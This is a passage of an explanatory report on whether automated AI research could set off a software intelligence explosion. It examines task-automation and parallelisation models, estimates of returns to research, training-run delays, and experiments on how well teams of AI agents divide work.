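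Parts of AI research suit this kind of search very well. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on the training code of a small language model, where each trial took about five minutes. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked, according to Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by about 11 percent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, though he did not consider them groundbreaking. Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates and tests many versions of a program, made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster.

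Mathematics has an even better test, because a computer can check a formal proof. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped to solve fifty-odd of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, that about six hundred remained unsolved, and that the next big advance in models might solve a few more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has since released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. A new model wrote them, so they are not evidence that more copies of an older model would have produced the same results.

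### Apples out of reach

Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but cannot reach the top of the tree. People can reach every apple but pick more slowly. The share of apples still on the tree is

apples left = s·e^(−h−a) + (1 − s)·e^(−h)

Here s is the share of apples within the robots' reach, h is how much searching people have done, and a is how much robots have done. Suppose there are 100 apples and robots can reach 40. Robots pick 25 of them in the first unit of searching, 9 in the second and 3 in the third. They can never pick more than 40, however much they search, whereas each unit of human searching removes the same fraction of whatever is left.

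An agent may therefore be worth a week of a professional's time, but a company that runs it twice doesn't get two weeks' work. The company does best by spending on agents until their returns fall to the level of people's, and then spending on people. Progress jumps when a more capable model arrives, then returns to its old pace. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to be smoother, because companies release models often and a human discovery can create new work for agents.

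An agent's apparent ability depends on whether other agents have already worked on the problem, so its value is hard to state. On optimisation problems, the two authors estimate the value of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

METR (2026) tried to measure the limit in money. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that each further 1 percent gain in speed takes about 16 hours of work, which METR priced at roughly $2,500.

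METR then ran six agents, starting from the record of March 2026, in which training took 86 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR measured them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements and then levelled off. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which at METR's price buys an improvement of little more than 1 percent.

METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the maximum speed-up. Earlier AI contributions to the contest may have left less for these agents to find. AI companies have also released stronger models since, which may do better. Once agents keep pace with people at every budget on a problem, more copies can stand in for people on that problem, and the measure will stop working because the two curves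 will no longer cross.

### A model with two limits

In the apple-picking model, robots are plentiful, and only their reach limits them. Tadepalli's model also limits the number of AI workers. It divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. The company has a fixed human staff, L, and a fixed stock of inference compute, which can run the equivalent of X human workers.

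Better software helps this company in two ways:

- Efficiency: when the software level A rises by 1 percent, the same chips supply η percent more AI workers. Tadepalli compares this to population growth.
- Capability: when A rises by 1 percent, the share of tasks that only people can do, 1 − α, shrinks by μ percent.

Task substitution (σ-task) measures how easily more output on some research tasks makes up for too little on others. If it is 0, research moves only as fast as its slowest task. If it is between 0 and 1, extra output elsewhere helps somewhat, but every task remains essential. Tadepalli uses 0.61.

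The table applies his formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers, a number chosen for illustration. The AI workers do the tasks they can, and the people concentrate on the rest. Each entry is the number of all-round researchers who would produce the same output.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1 million AI workers | 10 million AI workers | Unlimited AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,800 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
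| 90% | 207,000 | 315,000 | 366,000 |
| 99% | 959,000 | 7.8 million | 134 million |

Adding nine million AI workers increases research output by almost nothing when AI can do half the tasks, because people still have to do the other half, but it raises output eightfold when AI can do 99 percent. But a company that stays at one million AI workers gains little by automating the last 1 percent, since its total output cannot exceed that of its 1,001,000 workers.

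The last column depends heavily on σ-task. If σ-task were 0, unlimited AI labour on 90 percent of the tasks would raise output only tenfold, because the 1,000 people would still have to do the remaining tenth. At 0.61, the same AI labour raises output 366-fold.

### The two conditions for acceleration

However many AI workers there are, the human staff sets a ceiling on research:

maximum output = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ-task))

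A 1 percent rise in A raises this ceiling by μ/(1 − σ-task) percent and the number of AI workers by η percent. In the long run, research output grows at the slower of these two rates.

The rest follows from the research equation. Each 1 percent of extra research output speeds up progress by λ percent, while each 1 percent rise in A slows it by β percent. Progress accelerates only if the gain is larger than the loss whichever limit applies, which gives two conditions:

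λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ-task)β (capability)

Dividing each left-hand side by the right-hand side gives the efficiency returns and the capability returns, both of which must exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the usual r, applied to inference efficiency.

If only the efficiency condition holds, the AI population grows quickly, but the set of tasks left to people shrinks too slowly, and those tasks eventually limit the rate of progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If only the capability condition holds, AI takes over more and more tasks, but the company has to spread a nearly fixed AI population over them. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress then slows, as in Jones's growth model with a fixed population.

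These conditions describe the long run, so a company that fails one of them can still have a very large jump in output first. In the table, a company that could suddenly automate 90 percent of its tasks with a million AI workers would produce about 200 times as much research as its human staff alone. The pace of progress would rise by less, because some of the work would be duplicated. Acceleration might then fade, but from a much higher starting point.

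In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) also concludes that the gains from AI depend on what share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. He applies this to research in general, from cancer treatments to software.

Tadepalli's approach keeps the one-unit assumption within each task, where he treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply. He thinks this is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. That is probably true of writing test code, but choosing a research direction again raises the question of whether more students could stand in for Radford.

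### What past progress implies

Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency returns is the usual ratio of growth rates, with research staff as the only input:

efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are in log points per year. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight is on the fall in the cost of running open-weight models, at 1.17, and the rest is on three studies of training efficiency. Using the 1.17 alone would give returns of 1.36. One of the training studies counts only inventions that help models of every size equally. Its rate is 0.09, and using that alone would give returns of 0.1.

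The capability returns are harder to estimate, because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has divided its own model research into 378 categories and rated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled every 131 days, which is 1.93 log points a year.

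To turn this into a share of tasks, he assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes that research work has a Pareto tail, meaning that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work. METR's tasks give a k of 1.31, so the fraction is 60 percent. If people still had to do 10 percent of the work, one doubling would leave them 4 percent and the next 1.6 percent.

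About 46 percent of the growth in horizons came from better software. The rest came from more training compute, which a software intelligence explosion would have to do without. Putting the pieces together,

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 0.39 is 1 − σ-task. Tadepalli's unrounded inputs give 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At the central value, each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling set by human staff about 11-fold.

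Both conditions hold at the central values, efficiency only just. Tadepalli's simulation, with 200,000 random draws, shows how often each of them fails:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws, which helps explain why his result depends so heavily on the rate of efficiency gains. In this model, having too few AI workers is a more likely obstacle than limits on what they can do.

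The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Other reasonable ranges would change it. For example, nobody has measured σ-task for AI research, so he borrowed a value from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy.

The model also leaves out training compute and experiment compute, so an explosion could stall for lack of either even when both conditions hold. Other omissions could make it understate the chance of an explosion. It always leaves some tasks to people, so it cannot describe fully automated research. An AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on that task.

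### Testing the capability figure

The assumption about long tasks is the weakest part of the capability estimate. If task lengths followed a Pareto distribution, k would be about the same wherever the tail began. In METR's data, k rises from 0.52 for tasks longer than one hour to 0.73 for those longer than two hours and 1.31 for those longer than four. Tadepalli's central value comes from the four-hour cut-off, which leaves only 15 tasks.

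The longest measured task took 18.5 hours. METR's suite has 31 tasks with estimated lengths of eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. Since research projects often take weeks or months, the data probably understate how much work lies in long tasks, which would make k too high. If k is 0.52, each doubling of the horizon automates 30 percent of the remaining work instead of 60 percent, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4.

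Tadepalli's upper value for k, 1.87, comes from a study of programmers working on their own open-source projects. The researchers asked for tasks of at most two hours, so this sample also contains few long ones.

The growth of time horizons may not last either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Tadepalli uses a lower rate of about sevenfold a year. If he had used the average since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, the capability returns would be 2.3. With a k of 0.52, that rate gives 0.92, and the condition fails.

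The trend itself is based on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range leading models had reached in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could train its models on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally.

Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and the average task has about three of the 16 features METR uses to rate how messy real work is. A model might finish a day-long programming job of this kind and still be poor at deciding whether the job was worth doing. Tadepalli's method would count that decision as automated long before the programming, because it takes only five minutes.

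Most of these problems inflate the estimate of capability returns. The estimate starts well above 1, so no single correction here brings it below 1, but two together can. Lower capability returns make human-only tasks a more serious obstacle than they appear in the simulation. The corrections don't make the efficiency condition any easier to meet, and it remains close to its threshold.

### An exchange rate between ability and numbers

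Instead of deriving the outcome from a list of tasks, Cunningham and colleagues would measure directly how research responds when AI becomes more capable. They express AI labour as

effective AI labour = K × C^γ

where K is the number of AI workers and C is their capability. The exponent γ sets how many extra workers a gain in capability is worth. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3. One point on the index is then worth as much as 16 to 35 percent more workers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. A gap of ten points is worth between 4.5 and 20 times as many.

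These figures may be useful for comparing two similar models. The original difficulty returns over larger gaps in ability, because a fixed exchange rate implies that enough weak workers can always match a strong one.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research effort by about 15 percent. They take the returns to research to be 1 and estimate that multiplying software efficiency by 2.7, or one log point, adds about 6.5 index points, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5.

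For comparison, the index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic staff reported becoming about four times as productive. That works out at 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is probably exaggerated, but they expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve.

The threshold depends on the assumption that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough.

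Budgets offer another check. If a company spends its money well, the effect of one point is γ multiplied by the share of the research budget that pays for running AI workers. For the effect to reach 15 percent, that share would have to be about half even if γ is 0.3, and the whole budget if γ is 0.15. Outsiders have almost no data on the real share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

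AI might also accelerate only the parts of research it is good at. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which running a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one. If both use the same amount of compute at first, eliminating the compute one of them uses only doubles overall efficiency. The company would progress faster for a while, then return to the pace at which people improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results are easy to verify, such as making models run faster, than in designing new architectures.

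AI systems might similarly become much better at optimising algorithms, and so speed up their own improvement, without becoming much better at other work in the economy.

### Coding labour and research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, separates two abilities that a count of workers combines. Coding is the work of carrying out experiments. Research taste is the ability to set directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. The forecast has three stages:

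1. AI becomes able to replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. Its research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, at which point AI can do all the research.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers, until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

More coding labour helps mainly in the early stages. It then matters less and less because the company doesn't have enough compute to run all the experiments its AI workers could write. Better taste remains valuable because it gets more out of each experiment.

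In the fastest simulations, progress accelerates through improvements in AI's taste alone, without the need for more AI researchers. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". It occurs if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, the explosion may stall until the company gets more compute.

Tadepalli leaves out this possibility, and it weakens the case for treating efficiency as the main obstacle. But there is little evidence on how quickly AI's research taste improves, and the forecasters say that many of their parameters are guesses. One forecaster adds that more copies could help because a company with an enormous supply of AI labour could turn to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments.

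### More instances or larger models

A company with more effective compute, from chips or software, has to choose between running more instances of its current model and building a larger one. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat larger systems and large groups of AI agents as separate routes to superintelligence, and leave open which gives more ability for the same compute.

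By one estimate, if effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion instances for each one they can run today. But much useful work might require larger, more expensive systems, especially in competitive fields such as cyber-defence, in which case the number of instances would grow much more slowly.

The exchange rate that Cunningham and colleagues use allows a rough comparison. With 100 times as much effective compute, a company could run 100 times as many copies of its old model, or it could train a new model with 100 times as much compute. By the Chinchilla rule, it could then run only ten times as many copies. But the new model would score about 30 points higher on the capabilities index, and even with γ at 0.15, each copy would be worth about 90 of the old ones. The new model would therefore supply about nine times as much effective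 labour as the extra copies of the old one.

That result depends on extrapolating the exchange rate to a gap almost twice as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The estimate of γ also combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. If γ were below about 0.08, running more copies of the old model would be the better choice.

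## How far research can be divided among copies

A company with a million capable AI copies still has to find a million different things for them to do. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at once, so a research team that repeats another team's discovery adds almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles the number of cars made.

Forecasters often use the duplication parameter λ for everything that makes a large research staff less productive than its size suggests. That merges three different problems:

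- Copies may repeat one another's work. Each extra copy then adds less than the one before, but it always adds something.
- There may be a limit to how many copies can do useful work at one time with the methods then available. Copies beyond this parallelisation ceiling add nothing until the methods improve.
- Some steps cannot start until others have finished. These steps set a minimum time for a project, however large the staff.

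Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to describe how sequential steps limit a speedup. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S) times as fast. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the law to science. If AI did 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, science as a whole would speed up by only about 65 percent, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 67 percent.

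The table shows how much faster than a single copy a group would work if it had only one of these problems. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

| Copies | Duplicated effort, λ = 0.5 | Ceiling of 500 copies | 1 percent of the work must be done in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 500 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |

Of the three limits, duplicated effort is by far the worst with ten copies but the mildest with a million, so a small group's results can be very misleading about how a large one would do. A company can overcome duplicated effort by running still more copies, but it can raise a ceiling only by finding better ways to divide the work. To get through sequential steps sooner, it needs faster copies or shorter experiments.

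### A limit on useful labour

The only limit on dividing research among copies that the standard research equation includes is duplicated effort. Even with Davidson and Houlden's low median exponent of 0.3, enough copies would produce any pace of progress in the equation. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article summarising his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot be right.

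He gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the project, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later. The engineers have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so more engineers could usefully work at the same time. Without a simulator, extra engineers cannot shorten this sequence of steps.

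Trammell calls the simulator an example of parallelisation technology, which covers all the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results together. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is another example. His rule is that whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for dividing their work, limits the research that gets done:

effective research input = the smaller of (research input available, research input that can be used at once)

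He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, history provides little evidence of where the ceiling is, because research staffs rarely reached it. An AI population that grows a thousandfold might reach it quickly.

The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research input, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the research input but faster than the difficulty of research, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it only just keeps up with that difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress then continues at a steady exponential rate.

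The research equation shows where the boundaries lie. Suppose the ceiling rises by θ percent whenever the software level A rises by 1 percent. Once the ceiling limits research,

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λθ − β)

so progress accelerates only if θ is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. The table uses an r of 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' example, but with λ at 1. It assumes that the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months and that the ceiling limits research from the start. The values of θ are illustrative.

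| θ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.85 | 91% | about 4 years |
| 0.72 | 100% | never |
| 0.5 | 116% | never |

A modest lag therefore doubles the time it takes for progress to become ten times as fast, and a somewhat larger one prevents acceleration altogether. The margin is smaller if r is close to 1. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, the ceiling would have to grow at least 93 percent as fast as software. Estimates of r remain useful because an r below 1 rules out an explosion however fast the ceiling rises. But an r above 1 is not enough to predict one, and nobody has measured θ. Trammell still expects that automating research would probably produce an explosion, but he objects to inferring an explosion, and especially its timing, from past growth rates alone.

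### Experiments and training runs

Trammell shows that a company could not avoid sequential work by using more chips to try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's storage technology, a device that held them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

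Researchers often need the result of one experiment to decide which to run next. Training a model is also sequential, because each step adjusts the weights that the previous step produced. Extra chips can process more text within a step or run more experiments in parallel, but they cannot start a step before the previous one finishes. Faster chips would shorten each step, but a software intelligence explosion would have to happen on the chips available at the start.

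The longest sequence is usually the training run for a new leading model, which takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates how much this would slow an explosion. He divides the development cycle into finding better software and training a new model with it. By his median estimate, software has to double about five times before research on software becomes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company must also halve the training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of training efficiency to finish sooner instead of to train a more capable model. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

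That result assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also made a simple model in which runs are still long when AI takes over all the research, at which point software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. The next table shows how many months the software level in that model takes to become infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
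|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With the workforce held fixed, the first doubling would take 1.4 months in the top row and half a month in the bottom one. Retraining roughly triples the time if the first training run takes 100 days and roughly doubles it if that run takes 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or companies can make large gains without retraining.

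Both calculations assume that a training run needing half the computation can finish in half the time. But if a new method halves the computation in each step and leaves the number of steps unchanged, the chips may not be able to divide the smaller steps efficiently. Davidson says the delay could be much longer in that case.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons in their Forethought report to expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Companies choose how long to train by weighing the benefit of finishing early against the cost of computing power and how fast it is falling. When progress is very fast, a model that takes months to train may be outdated before it is finished, so companies would choose shorter runs. They could also improve existing models with brief additional training, better prompts or better scaffolding. Eth and Davidson accept that these methods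 may not be enough, and that r might not stay above 1 if every training run also had to be shorter than the last.

The time it takes to train a new model is a weaker objection to growth in the number of copies than to growth in their ability. A company can often reduce the cost of running its current model without training another, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits. The number of copies can then grow during a training run, but any gain in ability that requires a new model has to wait until the run finishes.

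### Coordination and shared errors

A large group must also decide who does what. Trammell writes that a million AI researchers are useful only to the extent that they make different plans, learn from one another's results, spread out over promising directions and combine what they find. *Agon* (2026) describes a similar problem in an automated research system intended to run many projects at once. The system reuses the same instructions for every project, so adding projects is easy. The main difficulty is deciding which project should continue, which result needs criticism and which line of work should stop.

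If each of a million copies wrote a 500-token note about its day's results, the notes would total 500 million tokens. By Chan and colleagues' central estimate, that is a thousand times as much as one copy writes in a day of research. Reading takes less compute than writing, but no copy could make good use of all that material. The copies would have to rely on summaries, which could leave out a result that mattered to a particular project.

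Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which Trammell considers a severe limitation at present. He writes that this could hold back instances of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 even if each were as clever as Einstein, since a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

Statistics gives a simple measure of what shared errors cost. Suppose n copies judge the same question, such as whether a line of research is worth pursuing, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The average of their judgments is then as accurate as the average of

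n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. If ρ is 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent judges, a thousand are worth 9.9 and a million are worth ten. Even a weak correlation makes nearly all the copies redundant for this purpose. The formula does not apply when copies do separate pieces of work, such as testing a thousand different changes to a program. Shared errors therefore do most harm where many copies have to agree on a decision, and a bad choice of direction can waste the work of all the rest.

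### Duplicating one excellent researcher

The dispute over Thorstad's scepticism about an intelligence explosion includes a thought experiment in which a leading AI company can copy its best engineer as often as it likes. The question is whether n copies would produce n times as much research.

Those who think research can largely be divided among copies compare the copies with the people a company would otherwise hire. The best engineers are scarce, so each new recruit is likely to be a little worse than the last, whereas every copy is as good as the original. The copies start with the same ideas and training, but like human engineers they could learn new subjects and change their minds, so copies that worked on different problems would become less alike.

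Sceptics agree that a few copies of a researcher would produce about proportionally more research. They expect thousands of copies to fall far short of a proportional gain, because all of them would have the same blind spots. Science often advances when people with different backgrounds collaborate or disagree fiercely, and identical copies would do little of either. On this view, running more copies of a language model is more like letting one model think for longer, and asking five instances for research ideas does not make the best idea five times as good.

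Evidence about computing power seems to support the sceptics. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains on problems such as chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If each tenfold increase in copies likewise improved research by one equal step, a thousand copies would bring three steps and a million would bring six.

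Each of these problems is a single task, so they are weaker evidence against dividing research among copies than they seem. A research programme contains many tasks, and copies can work on different ones. Whether a gain is linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every 400-point increase in the rating gap multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so if a player gains points steadily, their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

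The cloning argument is right about small numbers, and it makes a good case that an extra copy of an excellent researcher is worth at least as much as an extra recruit. This supports counting each copy as a full researcher when adding up research labour, E. But a company that hires n times as many people does not get n times as much research, and the argument does not show that λ is 1, that it is the same for clones as for people, or that it is constant up to a million copies. Clones share more errors than ordinary colleagues do, so their λ could be lower on problems where a new point of view matters.

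### How the ceiling could rise

The limit on how many researchers can work together could be much higher for AIs than for people. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows about a project, without years of education or months of settling in, and the two can exchange code and records of experiments. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in the limit. Small teams already show gains. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), four agents produced a better toast-making program in 4.9 hours than one agent did in 13.7.

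Depending on the size of the jump, the ceiling might stop acceleration early or have no effect until long after the period that most forecasts cover. Suppose the jump lifts the ceiling to 1,000 times the first AI workforce, and the ceiling then grows half as fast as software. The workforce could double about 20 times, a million-fold increase, before it reached the ceiling. If the ceiling started at only ten times the workforce, the workforce could double fewer than seven times.

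A company that reaches the ceiling can also trade copies for speed. In Dean's example, replacing 440,000 copies with 1,000 faster ones loses more than nine tenths of the output. But if only 1,000 copies can find useful work, the trade makes their thinking 30 times as fast without losing any output. The extra speed would help less with experiments, because a fast copy waits just as long for a training run as a slow one.

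In a 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that large human projects are hard to divide because ideas pass slowly between brains and each person has only a faint understanding of the whole. Instead of employing several human-level researchers, a company could build one system several times as large, and all its parts would share what it knew. In that case, a λ estimated from human teams would be too low.

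Companies could also make the copies less alike. Neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so Trammell expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams. But copies that differ are harder to run from one set of weights and may not all benefit from the same improvement.

Researchers are already working on better ways to divide tasks. *Adaptive parallel reasoning* (Xie and Lian, 2026) reviews models that decide for themselves when to split a problem, how many parts to work on at once and how to coordinate them. Such work could raise the limit on how far research can be divided, and AI researchers could do more of it. But this research also gets harder as it advances, takes time and can absorb only so many researchers at once, so a growing AI population doesn't guarantee that the limit will rise.

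Trammell suggests measuring how many agents can usefully work in parallel by giving larger and larger groups the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat work or get in one another's way, and researchers could test how far better coordination tools moved that point. The fixed period matters because a group that works longer also uses up the easy improvements, which could look like a limit on group size. He also proposes studying the speedrun's history. A larger group could have found improvements that work independently of one another at the same time, but those that depend on earlier ones probably had to come in order.

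## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

In July 2026 Trammell wrote that researchers had barely studied how many agents can usefully work on one problem. A few small experiments have varied team size, and AI companies have set teams of a thousand agents or more to work on mathematics. None of this is quite the test he proposed on the NanoGPT speedrun.

### How a test could measure λ

Suppose ten agents take a day to cut the speedrun's training time from 86 seconds to 80, and then a hundred agents start again from 86. The hundred have to find the same amount of improvement, so difficulty rises equally for both groups, and any difference in how long they take comes from the size of the group. In the research equation, the time needed is proportional to 1/n^λ, where n is the number of agents. Therefore

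λ = log(ratio of the times) ÷ log(ratio of the group sizes)

If the hundred agents need a tenth of a day, λ is 1. If they need a third of a day, λ is about 0.5, and if they need a whole day, the extra 90 agents contributed nothing.

Running each group for a fixed period, as Trammell proposes, is simpler, but a larger group reaches the harder improvements sooner, so difficulty could explain part of any shortfall. Recording when each group passes each level of performance would separate the effect of difficulty from that of group size.

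Each agent in such a test needs its own token budget, as each new copy in a growing AI population would have. A hundred agents then use ten times as much compute per hour as ten agents. To learn whether a group achieves anything that one agent working longer would not, researchers also need to test a single agent with the whole group's budget.

In the toast-making experiment with robots, four agents took 4.9 hours and one took 13.7, which gives a λ of at least 0.74 under the formula. But the four agents used about 40 percent more agent-hours in total than the single agent, and this is only one comparison, on a problem very different from AI research.

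### Small teams on a fixed budget

The most careful study of team structure comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models on six sets of tasks, alone and in teams of up to four agents, with the same tools, instructions and maximum amount of work for each team and each single agent. They tried four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together.
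- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the work and combines the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others can also message one another.

| Tasks | Success of one agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
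| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change was −0.3 percent, but individual results included very large gains and losses. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study news and regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team of agents assigned one member to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used much of the budget.

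On average, a single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had about a third as many successes per token, which suggests they used about three times as many tokens. The matched token budget was therefore probably an upper limit that single agents did not reach.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. This is their most robust result. It implies that a better model gains less from teamwork on a given task, though a company with a better model would presumably give it harder tasks.

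In a smaller experiment with one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, gained little from more than five agents under a lead agent, and its decentralised teams peaked earlier than Flash's. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar team size for building web applications. The tokens used per agent fell until a team had about eight agents, as the agents shared the work, and then rose because coordination used more tokens. This measure covers only token use, and a larger team might still finish sooner.

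The budgets in Kim and colleagues' study were tiny, which limits how much its discouraging results tell us about a population of millions. An average attempt used 4,800 tokens, about 1 percent of what Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's day. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts that a team of ten would take 157 turns, leaving about 31 tokens per turn, or roughly one sentence. Agents that have to share so few tokens can be expected to do poorly. The copies in a growing AI population would each bring their own compute, so the study is better evidence about how to spend a fixed budget than about λ.

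It also has little to do with AI research. The command-line tasks include some model training, but each model attempted only 20 of these tasks, and the margin of error on a single result was about 20 percentage points.

### Repeated attempts and divided work

The independent agents had the lowest average success rate, 37 percent, compared with 47 percent for one agent. The program that joined their answers did not compare them or choose the best one, so any wrong answer became part of the result. The lower rate therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that more attempts bring more successes.

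A reliable automatic test could greatly change the outcome. One agent completed 57 percent of the Minecraft tasks, while the independent teams of Kim and colleagues completed 17 percent. If three agents each made a full attempt and their failures were unrelated, at least one would succeed on 92 percent of the tasks, and the test could pick out the success. This comparison overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because it gives each agent a full budget and because copies of a model tend to fail on the same tasks. Even so, much of the value of extra attempts depends on having such a test.

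The benefit of repeated attempts also shrinks quickly. Under the same assumptions, going from three attempts to nine would raise the success rate only from 92 percent to almost 100. After that, more copies are useful only if somebody can give them other work.

Dividing the work does not always help either. *The Illusion of the Swarm* describes a University of British Columbia result that many teams whose agents all run on the same model can be replaced by a single agent, with similar quality and about half the tokens. Using one agent saves money, but a company in a hurry might still prefer the team.

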